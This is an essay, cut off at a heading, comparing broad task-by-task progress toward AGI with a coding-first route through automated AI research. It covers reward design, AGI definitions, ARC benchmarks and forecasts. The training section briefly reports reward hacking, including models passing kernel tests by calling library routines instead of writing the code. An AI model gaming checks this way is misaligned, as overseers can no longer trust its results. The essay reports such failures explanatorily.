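# Two paths to artificial general intelligence: broad gains across many tasks, or a lead in coding

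## The question and the claims being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as drafting contracts, planning experiments, keeping accounts and writing software. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, but most definitions include this breadth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the abilities of leading models as "jagged" because the models match experts on law and chemistry examinations but still fail at some basic tasks.

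People who expect AGI disagree about how the remaining gaps in AI's abilities will close. Some think developers will close them broadly, through many separate improvements and better models overall. Others think AI will first get far ahead at writing software and its other abilities will then follow, either because the skill carries over to other work or because AI research itself consists largely of writing and running code. The first group would look for AGI in offices, clinics and schools, and the second in the engineering departments of a few AI companies.

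### How a language model gets its abilities

Both paths involve large language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text and other data. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token a little more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in carrying out tasks.

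Developers then refine the base model. In one method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. The program might, for example, compare the model's answer with the correct one. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on this kind of training, contrasts it with preference tuning, in which a second model, trained to imitate human ratings, scores the attempts.

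The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt $i$ earned a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compared that reward with those of the other attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four of the 16 attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0 (ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore requires a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

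During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other developers used the same approach, and by December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling it the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Code suits this stage unusually well because tests can score a model's program without a person reading it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a complete reward function for programming tasks in about two dozen lines. The function runs tests on the model's program and returns 1 if they all pass within three seconds, and 0 otherwise. For *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at the chip company NVIDIA assembled 24,000 problems from programming competitions and set the reward equal to the share of tests that a solution passed, with a five-second limit.

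A short story or a business plan has no such test. A person or a model has to judge it, and using a model creates problems. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, gives one reason for avoiding such judges: errors in their scores could drown out the training signal. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks because models in long training runs find ways to score well without doing the task, a failure known as reward hacking. For the later model R1, it needed a judge of general helpfulness and prepared 66,000 pairs of answers to train one. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

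R1-Zero did very well on mathematics and coding, where programs can check answers, but DeepSeek-AI reports limited performance in writing and in answering open questions. These checks can be fooled. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write their own low-level code for graphics chips but passed the tests by calling ready-made library routines. Even so, a model can practise far more with a flawed test that takes five seconds than with a person reading its answers, so we would expect coding to be ahead of other skills whichever view of AGI is right.

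### Four mechanisms

The broad view relies on two mechanisms. One is task-by-task gains, in which each skill improves through its own data, training tasks and engineering. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, describes this work in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers build many simulated environments in which it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. For a niche in healthcare or finance, they find or generate text on the subject, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. Ng calls the process "piecemeal" but still expects it to drive rapid progress.

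The other broad mechanism is general gains, where one change improves many skills at once. Pretraining on the public web is the clearest case. Earlier programs did only one task, such as predicting house prices or playing chess, whereas a single pretraining run exposed a model to a very wide range of subjects. Increasing the model's size and training data then improved its performance on many of those subjects together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most progress before 2025 to this growth in model size and data, and an increasing share of the progress during 2025 to later training stages and to extra computing power at the time of use.

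The coding view also has two mechanisms, and its supporters do not always say which one they mean. One is transfer, in which practice on some tasks improves a model's performance on tasks it never practised. Jason Warner and Eiso Kant, who founded the AI company Poolside, rely on it in *Poolside's journey to AGI*, where they call software development the "fastest path to AGI". They argue that building large software systems takes planning, reasoning and the weighing of alternatives, and that a model which masters these in software can use them elsewhere. For example, a model might spend its training finding faults in programs by guessing at a cause, testing the guess and revising it. Transfer would mean that it also got better at diagnosing illnesses from patients' symptoms, with no extra medical training.

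Research acceleration requires no such carrying over. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, the research goes faster, and better models follow, including models that are better at things other than code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, offers an example in *Automating AI Research* (2026). Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the training code of a small language model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times, and in April 2026 a newer one reached 52 times. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to get to 4 times. If an AI company made similar savings on its real training code, it could run more experiments on the same chips, and one of those experiments might turn up a method that improves legal reasoning. (The test uses a small model on ordinary processors, so the figures are no measure of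 how much faster a whole company's research goes.)

The two mechanisms can combine. For example, coding agents could build the simulated browsers that Ng describes. The skill would then come from task-by-task work, and research acceleration would determine how quickly it was gained. Judging which mechanism mattered more requires estimating how long the same work would have taken without the coding agents.

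### Coding as a cause

Hardly anyone believes that skill at coding is itself AGI. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, sets out the coding route most explicitly, and it treats coding as the first of three stages. The first stage is an automated coder that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company. The second is a system that can take over AI research entirely because it also equals the best human researchers in research taste, meaning skill in choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The third is AI that equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work, which the group's August 2026 update equates with AGI. The group admits that its step from research ability to general ability is "very rough". Poolside's plan also has a separate last step, which is to extend its models' abilities from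 software to other fields.

The coding view is a claim about causes, so evidence that coding improved first is not enough to establish it. Coding might lead because code is easy to test, or because AI companies choose to work on it. Daniel Paleka argues in *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding* that every serious competitor is trying to automate one job, AI research, and that other work can wait. If he is right, the companies are betting that they can speed up AI research, but they could be wrong.

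A critic can accept that coding is ahead of other abilities but deny that this lead will matter much. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, argues that AI systems can lead their own improvement only once they have creativity, insight and broad competence. If so, much of the breadth has to come before the acceleration that was supposed to produce it. Clark thinks AI research demands less, because the field mostly advances when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and fix it, and very little of that requires radical new ideas. Much of the dispute over research acceleration depends on which description of AI research is more accurate.

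### Path, date, speed and value

Forecasters can agree on the path to AGI and still disagree about when it will arrive, though disputes about the path often turn into disputes about timing. Around the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project were using the same model with the same stages, but Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo had moved his date to mid-2028 by April 2026. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI system able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The dates moved by years without a change in the route. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR identifies an even wider spread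 within the same model, where a single uncertain parameter could shift the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The speed of progress after such a milestone, which forecasters call takeoff, is a separate question. In simulations with the AI Futures Project's model, takeoff ranges from one that lasts a few months to one that stalls until more computing power becomes available. After adjusting the model's output by judgement, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually everything) would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. A slow takeoff would not by itself refute the coding route, since coding could still have shortened the wait.

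The source of AI's economic value is the easiest of these matters to confuse with the path to general intelligence. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research and development. Epoch AI also doubts that AI will automate research before most other jobs, but a reader can accept the first claim without the second.

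Suppose coding agents take over the engineering at one AI company. Its research speeds up, and two years later it has a model that handles insurance claims, accounting and laboratory planning equally well. Customers everywhere give the model the same share of their work and pay the same fraction of the wages they save. At Epoch AI's ratio, about 95% of the company's income from the model would come from ordinary work and about 5% from research. The prediction that coding would lead to such a model and the prediction of that income split would then both be correct.

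### The two theses

A claim about the path to artificial general intelligence needs a test that it could fail. For example, in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra concedes is arbitrary. The AI Futures Project uses a similar test for an automated coder, which is met when the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

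The same method can separate the two views of AGI. It compares the time AI systems need to reach AGI once an automated coder exists with the time they would have needed from that point if coding had never pulled ahead. If the lead in coding halves that time, this counts in favour of the coding view, even if coding agents save the time by speeding up piecemeal work on other skills. The threshold of half is as arbitrary as Cotra's 25%, but it marks a point at which coding has become the main reason for the pace of progress.

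The coding thesis has two parts. The first is that an automated coder will arrive while AI systems still fall short of skilled people in many other kinds of cognitive work. The second is that this lead in coding will at least halve the time remaining until AGI, by transferring to other kinds of work or by speeding up research.

The broad thesis is that AI systems will reach AGI through task-by-task gains and general gains across many fields. On this view, an automated coder will either arrive no earlier than the other abilities or shorten the remaining time to AGI by less than half.

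## What makes a system general, and how breadth is measured

Both theses concern how long AI systems will take to reach AGI, so they depend on how AGI is defined. Some researchers count the tasks on which a system matches skilled people. Others compare its mental abilities one by one with a person's, or measure how efficiently it learns something new.

How AGI is defined settles part of the dispute in advance. If AGI means covering enough tasks, developers who add one skill after another are by definition getting closer to it, and only their speed is in doubt. But they could add a thousand skills and still have a system that needs just as much training for the next one, which would be no progress if AGI means learning efficiently.

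### Counting tasks against skilled people

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a widely used task-based definition in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does to a given standard). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives their thresholds. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. DeepMind's AlphaGo was a Virtuoso, but only at the board game Go. General systems from about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI".

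The comparison is with people who have the skill in question, so a system that translates contracts has to compete with translators. The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar by comparing AGI with the best experts in each field. A higher bar somewhat favours the coding thesis, because more progress is still needed after an automated coder arrives, and faster research can therefore save more time.

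When breadth is measured by counting tasks, the result depends on how the list divides them. If 300 of a list's 1,000 entries are software tasks, a system that can do only those covers 30% of the list. If the list instead combines those 300 into a single entry called "write software", the same system covers one entry in 701, or about 0.14%. Neither list is wrong, but coding looks like far more progress toward AGI on the first.

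*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a different objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the DeepMind scheme treats a system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Their version is more useful for following progress because a system can spend years between narrow and general.

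OpenAI weights tasks by their economic importance, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* takes this to mean that employers would prefer the AI for almost any job, which is stricter than "most" requires. Public test scores do not settle whether OpenAI's own models meet this definition. OpenAI reported no result on GDPval, a test built from professional work, when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as EconoTimes noted that October.

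### A profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It avoids an open-ended list of tasks by taking its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

Three of the list's ten entries concern memory: working memory, storing long-term memories and retrieving them. The other seven are mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, vision, hearing, speed and on-the-spot reasoning. Each entry is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. Each entry's points are split among specific skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, working out a hidden rule from examples is worth four points and planning is worth one.

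GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but none for storing long-term memories, such as what a user discussed the day before. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives totals for only these two models, so the framework has no official score for the much stronger models of late 2026.

Programming is not one of the ten abilities, so a lead in coding would raise a system's score only if it brought other abilities with it. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't register advances beyond that. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics a year before the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

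In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar scheme in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They also list ten abilities, but theirs include social cognition, attention and metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking). They would give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report where the system falls in the human range on each ability, without adding up the results. They conclude that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

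This scheme is strict about breadth and fairly lenient about depth, because it compares systems with adults in general rather than with people skilled at each task. It has little data behind it so far. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

A profile shows whether a system is jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. GPT-5, for example, solved calculus problems but could not remember a grocery list from one day to the next. A jagged system could still be an AGI if it matched skilled people on its weakest tasks and far surpassed them on its strongest. The systems of 2025 did not qualify because they were below the human level on their weakest tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes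 that this kind of definition requires parity across the whole profile.

Some weaknesses are hard to see because developers work around them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For instance, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time someone uses it. They argue that this is inefficient and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they concede that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

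### What an average can hide

Combining a profile of scores into one number requires deciding whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. For example, two systems might be scored out of 100 on ten abilities. System A scores 60 on all ten, while System B scores 100 on five and 20 on the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so low scores pull it down further. For B it is

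$$\left(100^5 \times 20^5\right)^{1/10} = \sqrt{100 \times 20} \approx 45$$

while for A it is still 60. The minimum, which records only the weakest ability, is 60 for A and 20 for B.

Now suppose B's developers can add 80 points in total. They could raise one weak ability from 20 to 100, or raise all five weak abilities from 20 to 36.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Abilities at 50 or above | Abilities at 70 or above |
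|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| B, one weak ability raised to 100 | 68 | 53 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| B, five weak abilities raised to 36 | 68 | 60 | 36 | 5 | 5 |

Mastering one more skill raises the average, the geometric mean and both counts, but leaves the minimum at 20. Spreading the effort raises the geometric mean and the minimum more, but doesn't change either count. The ranking of A and B also depends on the threshold, since A is fully general at a standard of 50 but has no qualifying abilities at 70. If coding is already one of B's five strong abilities, further progress in it changes nothing in the table.

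Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied this kind of calculation to the published profiles. Using a version of GPT-5's scores that averages 58, Fourati got a geometric mean of 16. The harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to low scores, was zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number, and the result of 16 depends on the number chosen. Replacing the zero with one point out of 100 would give a geometric mean of about 39.

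The geometric mean really is sensitive to the weakest ability, though. Fourati also considered a future model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 for memory storage. Its average would be just three points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 55.

The best measure depends on how people use the system. An employer who can give a person the parts of a job that the system does badly will care about something like its average ability, while one who wants the system to do the whole job will care about its weakest ability among those the job requires. As most researchers use the term, AGI is closer to the second case, so a rising average can overstate how near AGI is.

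### Learning efficiency and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet argued against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on this idea, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

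The foundation's ARC-AGI-2 test consists of visual puzzles in which the system infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The winning score in the 2025 competition was 24.03%. The 2026 winner reached 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, and people were able to solve all of them. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so a system that reaches the goal after hundreds of wasted moves scores poorly.

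ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup tailored to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the tailored setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that in December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in the tailored one.

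Between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the tailored setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI found in July that these two features roughly tripled an earlier model's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). ARC Prize now publishes both results but believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard setup. The complete system is more relevant to the question of how AI reaches AGI, because engineers or coding agents can improve the software around a model.

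These results blur the contrast between learning efficiently and accumulating skills. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open-source model, that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. Its agents tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the score to many separate choices about design, training and how the model was run, not to any single component, so piecemeal engineering produced a system that learns unfamiliar games quickly.

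Coding also helped. On ARC-AGI-2, Frieder's agents wrote and tested programs that turned one grid into another. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra built a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving patrols. A system that programs well can use programs to learn about other things, but these examples don't show whether practice at coding gave Astra its ability to discover the rules.

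It is also unclear what "efficiently" should include. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions inside the game, but not the computing power used for each action or the practice a model had beforehand. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 for the full set of games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game. A model trained on much of the public web also has a great deal of prior experience, which Chollet's original definition would count against it.

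### A system that cannot learn the job

A hypothetical system does any office task that has written instructions as well as the median professional. A hospital uses it to replace a purchasing manager who is retiring after 20 years. Nobody wrote down which suppliers deliver late, which surgeons will accept a substitute product or whom to call when a shipment gets stuck. A capable human successor would learn most of this in six months. After six months of handling the same calls and emails, the system still makes the same mistakes it made in its first week.

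*Levels of AGI* leaves unclear whether the system is general. Its table, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), describes a general system as handling a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". The system still qualifies as Competent AGI if learning is one of hundreds of tasks, because it does most of them well, but not if learning is a requirement. Under OpenAI's definition, the answer depends on how much paid work resembles the purchasing manager's.

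The system should fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, who warn that a model with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. But their example questions only test whether a model can recall a grocery list, summarise yesterday's draft of a novel, or apply a formatting standard from earlier in the week. A system with well-organised notes could do all of these and still never learn to run the hospital's purchasing.

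Chollet's definition excludes the system because people can acquire this skill and the system cannot. Yet it might get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where the human players attempted about nine games in 90 minutes. Success at ten-minute games with fixed rules is little evidence that a system can learn from six months of dealing with suppliers whose habits change.

If AGI has to match skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks, the system falls short, because so much skilled work involves learning on the job. Training a system in many office skills would therefore not be enough to reach AGI. Nor would building an automated coder, unless it helped researchers find a way for AI systems to learn as the new purchasing manager does.

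### The argument that AGI is already here

Early in 2026, a growing number of people on the social network X argued that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 were already AGI. The argument has some merit, because a single system could write software, answer difficult scientific questions and work in more languages than any person knows, and no individual human covers that range. Some added that the models were already intelligent enough and only needed the right software around them.

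Todd replied that beating a randomly chosen person is the wrong test, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. AI systems were also still worse than almost everyone at some things, including running a project for more than a couple of days, dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and learning from experience beyond about a week's worth of context. Todd thought some of the gaps were in the models' basic skills rather than in missing software, and that AGI has not arrived if someone still needs to build part of it.

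Part of that reply was soon out of date. Todd had pointed out that the best models could not beat children's Pokémon games, but by July OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Astra came out in September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made claims about it being AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, responded in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but did not accept its ARC score as proof of AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize, whose test Astra had nearly completed, did not claim that it was AGI either, because the test's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

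The case against calling these systems AGI is still stronger, though it now relies less on simple failures and more on how they handle long, open-ended work. If the people on X who call them AGI were right, the coding thesis would already be false, because AGI would have arrived in early 2026, before any automated coder.

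## The argument for broad, incremental gains

AI systems in late 2026 still struggle to run long, open-ended projects or to learn a job over several months. People who hold the broad view expect developers to close these gaps as they closed earlier ones. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. General competence consists of many different abilities.
2. Models gain these abilities mostly from more computing power, and from data and training tasks that developers build for one field after another.
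3. Great skill in one ability does not make up for lacking the others.
4. Research jobs, including those in AI research, require most of the abilities that other jobs require.
5. AI will therefore automate a wide range of work before it fully automates research, or at about the same time.

If the conclusion is right, fully automated research will arrive too late to make AGI come much sooner. Partial automation might still make human researchers much faster, even if the AI system did only the coding.

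### Erdil and Barnett's forecast

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the fullest version of this case in 2025, in the Epoch AI essay on broad automation. They were disagreeing with several heads of AI companies who expect AI to change the world mainly through science. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, has suggested that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Erdil and Barnett dispute the order this view implies, in which AI automates science first and everything else afterwards.

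Erdil and Barnett forecast that AI will slowly take on a wider set of tasks over the coming years, mainly because companies build more computing infrastructure and secondarily because researchers have better ideas. They expect businesses throughout the economy to use AI for more and more of their work, and economic growth to eventually speed up a great deal. By then, several waves of automation will have disrupted the labour market, so the public will have noticed AI's effects long before it transforms science or medicine. They call this a "general automation explosion" rather than an "intelligence explosion".

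They separately claim that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work, based partly on an estimate that research and development has driven only about 20% of American labour productivity growth since 1988.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used revenue to estimate when AI would fully automate remote work. Americans whose jobs can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year, and Erdil put the worldwide figure at roughly $20 trillion. He took this as the revenue that would correspond to full automation. If the chip company Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. However, Erdil expected the growth rate to fall by around 30% with each doubling. His median estimate for full automation was about 20 years, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

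Revenue depends on what customers have bought as well as on what AI systems can do. If an AI system could do all remote work but businesses took a decade to adopt it, Erdil's method would give a date close to the end of that decade. For the path to AGI, the important date is when the system could first do the work.

### Many abilities, or one way of thinking

The premise that general competence consists of many abilities is older than language models. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about it on a blog for much of 2008. The institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

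Hanson expected a gradual process in which many people improve many technologies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how thinking works could put a single AI system far ahead of everyone else.

The two debated again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street, and Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* explains their disagreement. Hanson asks the reader to suppose that powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI system around it. The system then searches for the next insight more efficiently than all the other teams together, rebuilds itself, and repeats this until it is extremely good at thinking in general. It could then learn the specific knowledge of every field within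 weeks, even if it started out knowing almost nothing.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think such insights exist. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common cause. Humans also came to dominate chimpanzees completely, although the two species are closely related. Hanson replied that the correlation between tests could have other causes, such as a difference in brain chemistry that affects every ability. He thought humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because language let them accumulate discoveries and pass them on, so no great change in the brain's design was necessary.

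Hanson argued partly from the history of innovation. Economists have found that most of innovation's value comes from many small improvements, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different, since it covers practically every mental task. He also cited Doug Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky admired. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that the program's lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle than its design.

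Events since then have favoured each of them on different points. Today's models depend heavily on text written by people, so the knowledge that Hanson called "mental content" has mattered a great deal. But a single design, the transformer, can learn this content from almost any field. Developers also train most new models from scratch instead of assembling them from parts that other teams have improved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small innovations spread from one system to the next.

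The premise still holds, because a single design can learn many separate abilities. A transformer trained on everything except contract law would learn very little contract law. However, the transformer's success weakens the idea that each ability needs its own invention.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, went further than Hanson and proposed that a general AI could be a large collection of services instead of a single system. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering some of it. When a request falls into a gap between the tiles, services that develop AI build a new one to fill it, and on this view general intelligence is the ability to keep adding services.

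Drexler expects this structure because much specialised knowledge is of little use outside its field. Organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and customer-relations staff can train at the same time in different places, because none of them has to wait for the others to finish. A chemical company needs all four, but their knowledge needs to overlap surprisingly little.

Language models have developed in a different direction. A single model can now translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions, whereas Drexler found it "difficult to imagine" what it could mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. He did have some evidence that specialisation would persist inside large systems. In one translation system, a managing component passed pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which developed specialities during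 training that nobody had assigned. But these specialities were odd details of grammar and meaning, not fields such as chemistry or finance, so they are only weak evidence that a model has to acquire the skills of different professions separately.

### Computing power and field-by-field training

The premise about how models gain abilities has two versions. In Andrew Ng's version, they gain them task by task. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he points out that a model that has read the entire public web still struggles to write in some styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably. People learn these skills from far less text and practice. Ng suggests that they may benefit from continuous feedback or better ways of representing what they see, along with other mechanisms that nobody yet understands. He expects many more years of piecemeal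 work until AI systems have something similar, though he allows that a breakthrough could shorten it.

Tamay Besiroglu, a former colleague of Erdil's at Epoch AI, offered a version of this argument based on general gains when he and Erdil spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. Over the previous decade, the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In that time AI had gained perhaps three major abilities: first playing complex games, then using language, and then reasoning abstractly, including in mathematics and code. That is about one for every three orders of magnitude.

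Besiroglu thought there might be room for three or four more orders of magnitude before the cost took up a substantial share of the world's output. At the same rate, this would add only one more major ability. He named three that might still be missing: staying coherent over very long periods, acting independently, and understanding images and other media as fully as a person does. The calculation explains why he and Erdil expected progress to be slow, but it relies on counting three past abilities. Counting mathematics and coding separately would give a faster rate from the same history.

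Patel objected that some recent abilities had taken little extra computing power to add. By his estimate, turning a model that continued text into ChatGPT took about 1% more computing power, and the training that produced reasoning models also used a small share of the total. He suggested that the models might already contain most of what an independent agent needs, too. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy to add only in hindsight. Anyone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and much more efficient ways of running the model. He expected that agency would also look simple once someone achieved it, after years of work on everything it depends on.

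His answer is fair about the past, but it doesn't show how much of the necessary work remained in 2025. Besiroglu said he would change his mind if, for example, a system could download an unfamiliar new video game and play it through to the end. By late 2026, OpenAI's models had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, an old game with plenty of guides online, and had done very well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are short. Neither result quite meets his test, but both came sooner than one would expect if major abilities arrive every three years.

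The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic doubt in 2020, when GPT-3 was new. Ngo contrasted a task-based route to advanced AI with one based on generalisation, and regarded the two as ends of a spectrum. The task-based route resembles the history of electricity, a very general technology that people had to adapt to each use separately. On the generalisation-based route, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training because it can reuse what it learned elsewhere.

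Ngo thought task-based training could achieve a lot wherever data was plentiful. It might produce superhuman self-driving cars, and even automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. But it would probably fail at jobs such as that of a chief executive, who sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches. Each of these tasks depends on the company's size, culture and rivals, and on how they will all change over decades. Developers could hardly simulate so much of the world, and there are far too few chief executives to provide the data. Yet people do learn the job, although neither evolution nor childhood prepared them for it directly. Ngo expected AI systems to learn it similarly, by acquiring skills such as planning from tasks with plenty of data and then applying them elsewhere.

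If Ngo is right, developers who add one field after another will get stuck before they reach AGI. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, accept that reinforcement learning tends to produce models that are good at little beyond the narrow tasks they practised. They attribute this to a shortage of data. No amount of computing power would have let researchers train GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, and in their view the practice environments of 2025 were just as inadequate. Some environments did not let the model search its messages or work with more than two other people. With enough rich and varied environments, they expect models to develop a general ability to act independently, and eventually to learn from their own successes and failures on the job.

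This reply combines the two routes by making training on many separate fields the way to get a system that generalises. There is a precedent in pretraining, where models picked up very general skills once the text was varied enough. It is still a prediction that practice environments will have the same effect, and the people making it have a commercial interest in it, since their company, Mechanize, sells such environments to AI laboratories. Mechanize's long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, and its founders reject the idea that automated research will come first, but the company is starting with software engineering.

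### Why one strong ability is not enough

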